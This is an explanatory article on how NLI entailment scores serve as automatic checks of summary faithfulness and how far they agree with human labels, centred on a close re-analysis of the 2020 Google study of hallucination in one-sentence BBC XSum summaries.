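# Entailment scores as a proxy for factual correctness in generated text, and how well they agree with human judgement

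## What an entailment score is and how its agreement with people is measured

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. An NLI model returns a probability for each of the three answers. Programs that summarise documents or answer questions from them often produce statements that the document does not support, and checking their output by hand is slow and expensive. Since 2019 researchers have therefore used the document as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, and treated the probability of entailment as a measure of support. An entailment score is that probability, or a single number calculated from several such probabilities.

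Anyone who wants to use the score instead of human readers needs to know how closely the two agree. The measured agreement depends on the question the readers answered, how their answers were combined into a single label, and the statistic used to compare labels with scores.

### Three labels and one probability

Most NLI models learn the task from sentence pairs that crowdworkers wrote to order. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions, one for each label. The instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave these examples:

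| Hypothesis | Relation to the premise | Label |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Definitely true | Entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Might be true | Neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Definitely false | Contradiction |

The resulting corpus, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. Photo captions cover a narrow range of language, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the exercise with sentences from ten genres, including government reports, telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs and is described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*.

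Writers for both corpora were told to use the given text "and what you know about the world", so entailment in these corpora means whatever a sensible reader would confidently infer, which is looser than logical consequence. The labels also depend on whether the two sentences are assumed to describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking and are neutral otherwise. Tying both captions to one photograph mostly resolved this ambiguity for SNLI. Assuming the same event also suits summaries, since a summary and its article are about the same events.

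To train a model, developers usually start from a general language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. The model takes in premise and hypothesis together and puts out three raw numbers, z_E, z_N and z_C, one per label. A standard formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(entailment) = e^(z_E) / (e^(z_E) + e^(z_N) + e^(z_C))

For instance, raw values of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67 for entailment, 0.24 for neutral and 0.09 for contradiction. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the human label for each pair. At test time, the entailment score is the probability of entailment, here 0.67.

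Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, computed the score this way for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, using a BERT model trained on MultiNLI. They warned that the training data were a poor match for this task. A MultiNLI premise is a single sentence, 22 words long on average, and a news article is far longer, so later methods split the texts into sentences. The training also doesn't ensure that a score of 0.67 on a news article means a two-in-three chance that people will find the summary supported, so the score is safest to use for ranking texts.

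"Neutral" is a valid label in the entailment corpora, but a neutral claim in a summary is an error, because a summary should report only what is in its source. For example, a summary of the caption above might mention puppies chasing a stick, which the caption neither supports nor rules out. The entailment probability penalises such additions, because any probability the model puts on neutral lowers the score as much as the same probability on contradiction. With the raw values above, a score that penalised only contradiction would be 0.91 instead of 0.67. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that brings eleven sets of human labels into one format, also counts claims marked "neutral" or "not enough information" as inconsistent with the source. When Maynez and colleagues retrained their classifier on their own human labels, they assigned every unfaithful summary to the neutral class.

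### Faithful is not the same as factual

A text is faithful if its source supports it and factual if it is true in the world. The two properties can come apart in both directions:

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | An article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and so does the summary. | A misprinted copy of the article gives the year as 2009, and the summary repeats 2009. |
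| **Unfaithful** | An article on the choice of a candidate for mayor of London never gives the election year. The summary correctly adds "2016". | The article gives 2019 for the vaccine, and the summary gives 2021. |

The misprint is invented. The 2021 error comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, and the addition of "2016" from Maynez and colleagues, who found it both in a machine's summary and in the journalist's own. (The machine's summary was false on another count, since it also made up a politician.)

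Researchers call unfaithful content hallucination and divide it into two types. Intrinsic hallucination misuses material found in the source, like the wrong vaccine year. Extrinsic hallucination is content that the source neither states nor implies, like the election year, and it may be true. Whether these types match the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" depends on how they are defined. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, while Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where the material came from, which gives a different result in some cases. In one of their examples, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. If a journalist then writes "President Obama", that is an intrinsic hallucination by their definition, though the phrase contradicts nothing in the article and was true when he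 was in office. An NLI annotator, free to use general knowledge, might well have labelled it entailed.

*TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably to mean that the source supports the text, whether or not the text is true. The paper uses this definition because readers can determine what a given document supports, whereas their judgements of truth in general depend on what they know and believe.

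An entailment score is, at best, a measure of faithfulness. Using it as evidence of truth also requires assuming that the source is true and that unsupported additions are usually false. How well faithfulness predicts truth depends on the gap between the share of faithful texts that are true and the share of unfaithful texts that are true. Suppose the sources are good and 98% of faithful texts are true. If only 8% of unfaithful texts are true, the gap is 90 points and faithfulness is an excellent proxy for truth. If the writer is well informed and 70% of unfaithful texts are true, the gap shrinks to 28 points, and even a perfect faithfulness checker would reject many true statements.

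Maynez and colleagues give some support for the second assumption, since they judged over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from four machine summarisers to be wrong. Those summarisers date from 2020 or earlier, and the share should fall as models encode more factual knowledge.

### How human labels are made

A test set needs one label per text, and one reader is rarely enough to supply it. Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of their pairs of short sentences to four more workers each, and used the label chosen by at least three of the five people as the gold label. Of these pairs, 98% had such a majority, but all five people agreed on only 58%. Williams and colleagues report almost identical figures for MultiNLI.

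The rule for combining annotators' votes can greatly change how many summaries count as faithful. Maynez and colleagues asked three trained annotators to mark the unsupported words in each of 2,500 summaries, and counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three had marked the same word. By that standard, about 23% of the summaries were faithful, averaged over the four systems and the journalists. *TRUE* reused these annotations but let a majority decide whether a summary contained a hallucination, and the faithful share dropped to 10%. For another dataset, SummEval, *TRUE* counted a summary as faithful only if every expert had given it the top mark for consistency. Each rule is reasonable, but a checker that does well under one may look worse under another.

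To report how far annotators agree, researchers mostly use kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 200 summaries, each calls 180 of them faithful, and they agree on 182, or 91%. Two people who said "faithful" nine times in ten at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, and here it is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Its value depends on how chance agreement is estimated. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that Fleiss' kappa estimates it from the labels people gave, while Randolph's kappa assumes that every label is equally likely. On the same 200 summaries, Randolph's kappa would be 0.82.

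Annotator agreement on SNLI, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The low agreement on neutral is a problem for checking summaries, because separating supported text from unsupported additions means distinguishing entailment from neutral. Maynez and colleagues' annotators, who marked single words as faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic, reached a kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 depending on the system.

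### Three measures on eight summaries

Here is an invented test set of eight summaries, four of them faithful according to the readers. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Summary | Entailment score | Rank | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 8 | Faithful |
| B | 0.90 | 7 | Faithful |
| C | 0.80 | 6 | Unfaithful |
| D | 0.70 | 5 | Faithful |
| E | 0.40 | 4 | Unfaithful |
| F | 0.30 | 3 | Faithful |
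| G | 0.20 | 2 | Unfaithful |
| H | 0.05 | 1 | Unfaithful |

ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. There are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs. A and B each score higher than all four unfaithful summaries, D scores higher than three and F higher than two, which makes 13 pairs out of 16, or 0.81. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The name refers to the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of faithful texts above a cut-off against the share of unfaithful texts above it as the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. This area equals the share of pairs in which the faithful text scores higher, a result that *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil.

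Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the checker accepts three of the four faithful summaries and rejects three of the four unfaithful ones, and the average of the two shares is 0.75. Averaging the shares prevents a checker from scoring well by giving every text the same verdict. On a set where only one text in ten is faithful, rejecting everything is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Very different behaviour can still produce the same balanced accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.85, the checker rejects all the unfaithful summaries but also half of the faithful ones, which again gives 0.75.

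Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of raw values. It runs from −1, when the two rankings are exact reverses of each other, to 1, when they are identical. Tied items share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the four unfaithful labels all get rank 2.5 and the four faithful labels all get 6.5. The Spearman correlation for the eight summaries is 0.55.

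### Why correlations from different datasets do not compare

The Spearman figure looks much worse than the other two, partly because a useless score gets 0 rather than 0.5. It also can't reach 1 when the scores have no ties, because the labels take only two values and so tie all the texts that share a label. The maximum depends on p, the share of faithful texts.

To derive the exact link, suppose there are n texts with no tied scores, of which n_F are faithful and n_U are unfaithful.

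1. With only two label values, any two numbers can stand for them without changing the correlation. Use 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. The standard deviation of the labels is then √(p(1−p)).
2. The covariance between labels and score ranks is p(1−p) times the gap between the mean rank of the faithful texts and the mean rank of the unfaithful ones.
3. A text's rank is 1 plus the number of texts below it. An average faithful text has AUC × n_U unfaithful texts below it and (n_F − 1)/2 faithful ones. An average unfaithful text has (1 − AUC) × n_F faithful texts below it and (n_U − 1)/2 unfaithful ones. Subtracting one mean rank from the other leaves n × (AUC − 0.5).
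4. The ranks 1 to n have a standard deviation of √((n² − 1)/12), which is close to n/√12 once n is large.

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels n and gives

Spearman = 2√3 · √(p(1−p)) · (AUC − 0.5)

For the eight summaries the formula gives 0.541. The exact value is 0.546, and the small difference comes from the approximation in step 4. Setting AUC to 1 gives the ceiling:

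| Share of faithful texts | Spearman of a perfect score | Spearman when AUC is 0.8125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, also derive a linear relation between the two measures that changes with the share of positive cases. Their constants differ because their definition of Spearman correlation treats tied labels differently.

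The effect is substantial in real data. In the datasets that *TRUE* collected, the share of faithful texts ranges from 10.2% for the BBC summaries to 81.6% for SummEval. A Spearman correlation of 0.50 would mean an AUC of about 0.98 on the first and about 0.87 on the second. A reader could not tell from the correlation alone that one checker was nearly flawless and the other was not. Maynez and colleagues' correlations for the entailment score, 0.431 with faithfulness and 0.264 with factuality, should be read with the same care. The formula holds exactly only for yes/no labels and untied scores, and the maximum possible correlation is different for graded human ratings. Elangovan and colleagues also point out that rating 100 texts on a five-point scale produces so many ties that the meaning of a rank correlation is disputed.

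*TRUE* recommends AUC over correlation for this sort of reason. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared measures for yes/no classifiers and found that AUC barely changed with the share of positive cases, while balanced accuracy and kappa, computed at a cut-off of 0.5, varied more. In principle, balanced accuracy should not depend on that share either, because it measures accuracy separately within each class. Its weakness is the cut-off, which may suit one collection of texts but not another.

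AUC doesn't show how many of a checker's alarms will be false. If a checker catches 75% of unfaithful texts and passes 75% of faithful ones, then in a set of 1,000 texts of which 20 are unfaithful, it will flag 15 unfaithful texts and 245 faithful ones. Someone who has to read the flagged texts will care more about the number of false alarms than about any of the three measures.

### What wrong labels do to the figures

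So far the human labels have counted as correct. When some are wrong, every measure of agreement usually drops, even for a checker that makes no mistakes. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, work out the size of the drop. Their subject is training on bad labels, but the algebra holds for testing too. Let π be the share of truly faithful texts among those labelled faithful, and π′ the share of truly faithful texts among those labelled unfaithful. Then

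observed AUC − 0.5 = (π − π′) × (true AUC − 0.5)

If one label in ten is wrong in each group, π is 0.9 and π′ is 0.1, so the amount by which AUC exceeds 0.5 shrinks by a fifth. A true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82, and a perfect checker's AUC is measured as 0.90. Balanced accuracy's excess over 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. So does Spearman correlation if the labelled share of faithful texts stays the same, which lowers its ceiling at p = 0.5 from 0.87 to 0.69. If the error rates are known, dividing the reduced quantity by π − π′ recovers its true value.

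All this assumes that annotators' errors are unrelated to the score once the text's actual correctness is taken into account, which is often doubtful. A tired annotator and an NLI model can both miss a swapped name deep in a long article. The wrong label then agrees with the wrong score, which raises the observed agreement.

Noise can flatter a checker in another way, by making the humans it is compared with look bad. Elangovan and colleagues had a general language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, do the NLI task on MultiNLI and sorted the pairs by how far the five annotators agreed:

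| Agreement among the five annotators | Share of pairs | Among people | Human majority against model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The last two columns show Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure closely related to kappa. In the top row, the model seems to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other, but it falls well short on the pairs with a clear answer. People score 1.00 on those pairs by construction, because the group contains only unanimous pairs, so comparing that score with the model's 0.83 is not quite fair. The drop from 0.83 to 0.37 is harder to explain away, although it does not isolate the effect of noise, because pairs that divide people may also be harder for a model. Elangovan and colleagues also ran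 a simulation in which a labeller that guessed at random seemed to perform acceptably when enough of the human labels conflicted, since a random label can hardly worsen agreement where two people already disagree.

They have a more basic objection to using kappa and related statistics on machines. These statistics discount random errors, which would change if the annotator repeated the work. A model's errors tend to be systematic, with the same mistake made every time, and a chance correction cannot detect that.

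### Single texts and whole systems

All the measures above compare scores with labels text by text, which is called example-level agreement. Many papers instead report system-level agreement. They average the scores and the human labels over all of each summariser's outputs, then check whether the two averages rank the summarisers in the same order.

A score can rank systems well even if it is almost useless for single texts, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose faithful summaries score 0.60 on average and unfaithful ones 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in both groups. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the AUC is only about 0.59, so the score is a poor guide to whether any particular summary is safe to publish. But a summariser that is faithful 80% of the time would have an expected average score of 0.58, and one that is faithful 20% of the time would have 0.52. Over 500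 summaries each, the standard error of each average is a little over 0.01, so the better summariser will nearly always score higher.

System-level correlations are also calculated from very few data points. With four systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the Spearman correlation from 1.0 to 0.8. *TRUE* rejects system-level correlations for judging checkers because they do not show how well a method makes yes/no decisions about single texts, which filtering out bad output requires.

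Published figures mix the two levels. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed the papers that introduced a range of automatic measures of text quality, from word-overlap counts to prompted language models. Nearly all the papers reported good correlation with human judgement, but they used different tasks, datasets and correlation coefficients, and some calculated the correlation for whole systems and others for single passages. A higher figure in one paper therefore does not indicate a better measure.

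## The 2020 Google study of one-sentence news summaries

Maynez and colleagues, all at Google, published the study behind the correlations of 0.431 and 0.264 in July 2020. They mainly wanted to know how often summarisers invent things, so they spent most of their effort on having people read and label the summaries. They then compared several automatic measures with those labels, and the entailment score agreed with the labels much better than the others did. *TRUE* later adopted their way of computing the entailment score.

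### The summaries and their readers

The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles. Each article opens with a one-sentence introduction by its journalist, which XSum uses as the summary of the rest. A summariser trained on XSum learns to generate this introduction from the rest of the article.

The Google team chose XSum partly because annotators can check one sentence faster than a paragraph. They also wanted a task that a system can't solve by copying sentences out of the article. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) reports that for 50 XSum articles, 39% of the words in the journalists' summaries had no match in the article. The figure was 17% for 50 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, another standard news collection.

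From the part of XSum reserved for testing, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each. One was the journalist's own sentence. The other four came from these systems:

- PTGen, a recurrent neural network that can copy words from the article
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics
- TranS2S, a Transformer trained on XSum from random starting weights
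- BertS2S, a Transformer of the same size whose training started from the weights of BERT, and so from a model of general text

They left out a fifth system, a fine-tuned GPT model, because its summaries overlapped far less with the journalists' sentences than the other systems' summaries did.

The annotators spoke fluent English and had trained in two pilot rounds. Three of them read each of the 2,500 summaries next to its article. They had strict instructions to ignore the quality of the writing, mark every stretch of words that the article did not support, and label each stretch as intrinsic or extrinsic. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as hallucinations.

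Some of the marks were coarse. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, which describes the released labels, includes a summary about the golfer Rory McIlroy leading a tournament by one shot. The annotator marked the entire summary as a single extrinsic hallucination.

In a second round, three annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 system summaries with at least one mark, out of 2,000, was true. They could consult the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as true only if they found evidence for everything in it, and as false if anything in it contradicted the article. The team did not check the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be true, or the 131 summaries without marks.

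### How much was unsupported, and how much was false

The percentages below use the unanimous rule, which counts only words that all three annotators marked. The "faithful or true" column also includes the unfaithful summaries that all three judged true.

| Summaries by | Faithful | Faithful or true | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 26.9 | 34.7 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 16.9 |
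| PTGen | 24.7 | 27.3 | 75.3 | 63.3 | 19.9 |
| TConvS2S | 21.5 | 26.9 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 17.7 |
| TranS2S | 20.7 | 25.3 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 19.1 |
| Journalists | 23.1 | not checked | 76.9 | 73.1 | 7.4 |

In every row, more than 70% of summaries contain hallucinations, most of them extrinsic. The journalists did no better than the systems on this count, because the introductions they wrote often contain facts that the article never repeats. Systems trained on such pairs learn to add facts too, but without a reporter's knowledge. The training data doesn't explain everything, because the systems also misused material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of the document as a whole.

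The Google researchers also argued that if hallucination is a problem in single sentences, it must be one in longer summaries, which are harder to write. They may be right, but the 70% rate does not apply to longer summaries. In SummEval, experts gave the top score for consistency to 82% of the summaries, which are longer and come from CNN and Daily Mail articles.

The paper's best-known finding on truth is that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Pooling the four systems, only 6.4% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true, so the claim holds overall. For BertS2S the share was 10.3%, which puts its error rate just under 90%. The counting was strict in two ways:

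- The annotators judged whole summaries. A correct addition counted as erroneous if anything else in the sentence was false.
- All three annotators had to call a summary true, so a split vote counted against it.

The 90% figure therefore applies to summaries that contain an extrinsic hallucination, and the share of individual additions that were wrong could be lower. BertS2S had the most true additions, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to BERT's pretraining on general text.

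According to the appendix, the annotators agreed more closely on truth (kappa of 0.88 to 0.91) than on the three-way labelling of single words (0.67 to 0.73). This counts slightly against *TRUE*'s reason for leaving truth aside, though the annotators had a search engine and only two possible answers when judging truth. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports a kappa of 0.80 for its version of the same data, which labels each summary as either consistent or inconsistent.

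### The scorer and its rivals

Maynez and colleagues computed the entailment score with BERT-Large trained on MultiNLI. BERT-Large is the larger of the two original BERT models. They gave it whole articles rather than single sentences and did not adapt it to news.

The paper twice states the direction of entailment backwards. The passage introducing the scores says that a summary should ideally "entail the document", and a table caption makes the same mistake. The later account of the selection experiment correctly has the document entailing the summary. Nearly every good summary would fail the reversed test, because a single sentence about a by-election cannot entail a full article with dozens of other facts in it.

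They compared the entailment score with three other kinds of measure:

- ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, here the journalist's sentence. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.
- BERTScore also compares the summary with the journalist's sentence, but it matches words by similarity of meaning, as measured by BERT, so that synonyms can count.
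- The question-answering measure generates questions and answers from the summary, has a second model answer the questions from the article, and counts how often the answers match.

These are the Spearman correlations with the human judgements, given as absolute values:

| Measure | Compares the summary with | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Journalist's sentence | 0.197 | 0.125 |
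| ROUGE-2 | Journalist's sentence | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | Journalist's sentence | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | Journalist's sentence | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | Article | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | Article | 0.431 | 0.264 |

ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with the journalist's sentence, not with the article, and 77% of those sentences contained something the article did not support. A summary that contains the same unsupported detail as the journalist's sentence gets a higher ROUGE score, so the metrics' weak correlation with faithfulness is about what one would expect.

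Maynez and colleagues were surprised that question answering failed, since the method does use the article. They suspected that errors were accumulating along the chain of models. In one of their examples, TConvS2S produced a summary in which a coal mine in South Yorkshire collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed. The answer from the article was also "coal", so the nonsensical summary passed. Later versions of the method did far better, so this result is little evidence against question answering in general.

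The annotators also marked repetition and incoherence in the summaries, and neither had a correlation above 0.09 with faithfulness or truth. Newer systems wrote more fluent summaries (incoherence fell from 20% of PTGen's summaries to under 10% of BertS2S's), but a reader could tell almost nothing about whether a particular summary was faithful from how fluent it was.

### What a correlation of 0.431 amounts to

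Maynez and colleagues follow a common convention in calling the correlation of 0.431 "moderate" and the one of 0.264 "weak". That convention doesn't account for yes/no labels, which limit how high a Spearman correlation can go. Across the four systems, 23.5% of summaries were faithful by the unanimous rule. At that share, even a score that ranked every faithful summary above every unfaithful one would reach a correlation of only 0.73.

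The formula from the previous section converts the correlations into AUC. For illustration, suppose the human labels were yes/no and had the shares in the results table, 23.5% faithful and 28.6% faithful or true:

- For faithfulness, AUC = 0.5 + 0.431 / (2√3 × √(0.235 × 0.765)) = 0.79
- For factuality, AUC = 0.5 + 0.264 / (2√3 × √(0.286 × 0.714)) = 0.67

On this reading, a faithful summary would outscore an unfaithful one about 80% of the time. The same conversion gives 63% for ROUGE-1 and 53% for question answering, the latter close to the 50% expected from guessing.

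The conversion's weak point is its assumption about the labels, because the paper doesn't define its "human scores". They might be unanimous verdicts, majority verdicts or the number of annotators who found a problem. With the 10.2% share that a majority rule produces, 0.431 would convert to an AUC of 0.91. That is hard to believe, since a much larger NLI model in *TRUE* only reached 0.78 on those labels.

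Graded labels would need a different conversion. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) extends AUC to outcomes with more than two values. The extended measure equals AUC for yes/no outcomes, and it is a linear function of the Spearman correlation when no two outcomes are equal. Since a useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, that function has to be (1 + Spearman)/2, which gives 0.72 for faithfulness and 0.63 for factuality. A count of three annotators' votes would fall between the yes/no case and the case with no ties.

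The figure of 0.79 may also be too high. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUC of 0.79 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 72%. Laban and colleagues tested a similar model, also trained on MultiNLI and given whole articles, and it scored only 57.5% on half of these summaries. They used different labels and had to choose a cut-off, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

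### Why the score agrees less with truth

Some of the drop from 0.431 to 0.264 was unavoidable. In addition to the 23.5% of system summaries that were faithful, 5.1% were unfaithful but true. A score that tests whether the article supports a summary should rate those 5.1% low, but these low ratings count as errors when the score is used to judge truth.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the score responds to truth only through support, so that true but unsupported summaries score like any other unfaithful ones. Then

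correlation with truth = correlation with faithfulness × correlation between the two human labels

The results table counts every faithful summary as true. With F for the share that is faithful and T for the share that is faithful or true, the correlation between the two labels is then

√( F(1 − T) / (T(1 − F)) ) = √( 0.235 × 0.714 / (0.286 × 0.765) ) = 0.88

The predicted correlation with truth is 0.431 × 0.88, or 0.38. The reported correlation is 0.264, so true additions explain less than a third of the drop from 0.431.

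The model could have scored summaries with true additions low enough to account for the rest, but this is not very likely. Those summaries would have to average around the 14th percentile of all scores, while unfaithful summaries in general average about the 43rd.

The other rows of the correlation table suggest that the drop probably comes from the labels instead. Moving from faithful to factual lowers every measure's correlation by between 30% and 41%, so the entailment score's drop of 39% is typical. This includes ROUGE and BERTScore, which don't use the article and so don't penalize a true addition just because the article lacks it.

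One possible cause is the summaries on which the annotators disagreed. Under the unanimous rule, about 1,530 system summaries were hallucinated, yet 1,869 were checked for truth. So the results table counted some 340 summaries as faithful even though one or two annotators had marked something in them, and the second group of annotators may well have judged some of these false. If the correlations used those verdicts, the two sets of labels would overlap less than the table implies, and every measure would show lower agreement. The paper doesn't give enough detail to settle this. Either way, 0.264 is a shaky estimate of how well entailment tracks truth, and part of the shortfall may not be due to the entailment score.

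### Ranking the four systems

Maynez and colleagues also report how the NLI model classified each system's summaries. They don't compare these percentages with the human ones directly, but their tables allow it:

| Summaries by | Model: entailed | People: faithful | Excess | Model: contradiction | People: intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S | 41.8 | 26.9 | 14.9 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| PTGen | 38.4 | 24.7 | 13.7 | 27.2 | 19.9 |
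| TranS2S | 34.6 | 20.7 | 13.9 | 25.6 | 19.1 |
| TConvS2S | 29.6 | 21.5 | 8.1 | 33.0 | 17.7 |
| Journalists | 32.8 | 23.1 | 9.7 | 20.0 | 7.4 |

The model overestimated the percentage of faithful summaries from every source, by 8 to 15 percentage points. Across the four systems, it classified 36.1% of summaries as entailed, but only 23.5% were faithful. At least 35% of the summaries it classified as entailed were therefore unfaithful, even if they included every faithful one. Under the majority rule, with the journalists included, that minimum rises to 71%. The percentage of summaries that such a model classifies as entailed is not a reliable estimate of the percentage that are faithful.

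A stricter cut-off would lower the overall level, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the differences between rows. The excess is nearly twice as large for BertS2S as for TConvS2S, so the gap between them is 12 points by the entailment model's count but only 5 by the human count.

The entailment model also overcounted contradictions. It classified a fifth of the journalists' sentences as contradicting their own articles. The annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4% of them, and even an intrinsic hallucination does not always contradict the article, as the "President Obama" example showed.

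The model ranks BertS2S first and PTGen second, as the annotators do, but swaps the other two, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.8, or 0.7 with the journalists included. However, the four systems are too close together to show whether entailment scores rank systems well. The annotators separated TConvS2S from TranS2S by 0.8 percentage points, or about four summaries in 500, and BertS2S from PTGen by 2.2 points. With 500 summaries per system, the standard error of such a difference is between 2 and 3 points, so another sample of articles could easily have produced a different human ranking.

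### Choosing the most entailed of four summaries

In the paper's most practical test, Maynez and colleagues chose the summary with the highest probability of entailment from the four system summaries of each article. Annotators had already labelled every candidate, so evaluating the choices required no new annotation. The researchers then trained the NLI model further on the study's faithfulness labels and repeated the selection, scoring only summaries that the model had not trained on.

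| Summary kept | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Faithful (%) | Faithful or true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always BertS2S | 38.42 | 16.96 | 31.27 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| Most entailed | 35.93 | 14.02 | 28.87 | 31.5 | 38.6 |
| Most entailed, after further training | 37.31 | 15.21 | 30.12 | 31.7 | 38.8 |

Selection raised the share of faithful summaries by 4.6 points over the best single system, or about 23 more in 500, and by 8 points over picking one of the four at random. It also lowered ROUGE scores, as expected, since summaries from three of the four systems resembled the journalists' sentences less than those from BertS2S did.

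The share of summaries that were faithful or true rose by less, 3.9 points. The share that were true but not faithful fell from 7.8% to 7.1%. This tiny drop is in the direction one would expect from a score that penalises unsupported additions whether or not they are true.

Further training on the human labels raised faithfulness by 0.2 points, or one summary in 500, which is too small a difference to be evidence of improvement. It recovered about half of the lost ROUGE. Maynez and colleagues expected larger gains from more training data.

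Choosing the summary with the highest entailment score improved faithfulness, but by less than the correlation might suggest. If the AUC really was 0.79, the scores followed a bell curve, and the four candidates for an article were as unrelated as summaries of four different articles, this method would produce a faithful summary about 46% of the time. In the experiment, it did so 31.5% of the time.

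The most likely explanation is that the four systems tended to fail on the same articles. If an article is hard to summarise in one sentence without adding background, all four candidates will tend to be unfaithful, and no method of selection can help. The correlation is calculated across all articles, so a score can correlate well with human judgement by giving low marks to every summary of a difficult article, which does not help in choosing between the four summaries of that article. The paper does not report how many articles had at least one faithful candidate, so readers cannot tell how close the selection came to the best achievable result.

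Maynez and colleagues point out that if the entailment score is used as a target, a system could get the highest score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. They therefore recommend pairing the score with a measure such as ROUGE.

### How later work has used the study

The evidence covers only one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, generated by four systems from 2020 or earlier. On these summaries, the entailment score agreed with human judgements of faithfulness better than the other measures tested, and well enough to improve the choice between candidate summaries. The abstract makes no broader claim and mentions only faithfulness.

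In their conclusion, Maynez and colleagues go further and call measures based on semantic inference "better representations of true summarization quality", but nobody in the study rated overall quality. They also count question answering as an inference-based measure, and it came last, so the result holds only for the entailment score.

Some later descriptions of the study get basic facts wrong. Katwe and colleagues write that it found hallucinations in "over 30%" of generated summaries, but the figure was over 70%. They also say it showed that ROUGE does not correlate with faithfulness. The correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.20, but with about 2,000 summaries they are many standard errors from zero. The Hugging Face card calls the judgements crowdsourced, while the paper describes specially trained annotators who had completed two pilot studies.

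A subtler problem is treating the 90% figure as a general fact about summarisers. Laban and colleagues cite the study as showing that "current automatic summarizers are predominantly inaccurate when inconsistent", and so merge intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations into one label. That decision is sound for these 2,000 summaries, because treating every unsupported summary as false would be right 93% of the time. But the figure depends on how much general knowledge the summariser has. The share of unfaithful summaries that were true was already higher for BertS2S (10.7%) than for PTGen (3.5%), even though BertS2S's only general knowledge came from BERT.

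The method is still in use, in altered forms. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which extracts evidence for fact-checking, measures faithfulness with an NLI model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, but compares short passages instead of whole articles and adds a penalty for copying. *PrefixNLI* (2025) keeps the whole document as the premise but replaces the general NLI model with MiniCheck, which was built to check faithfulness and checks the summary one sentence at a time. The correlation of 0.431 doesn't apply to either paper, because both the models and the texts have changed.

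## Statements that are true but not in the source

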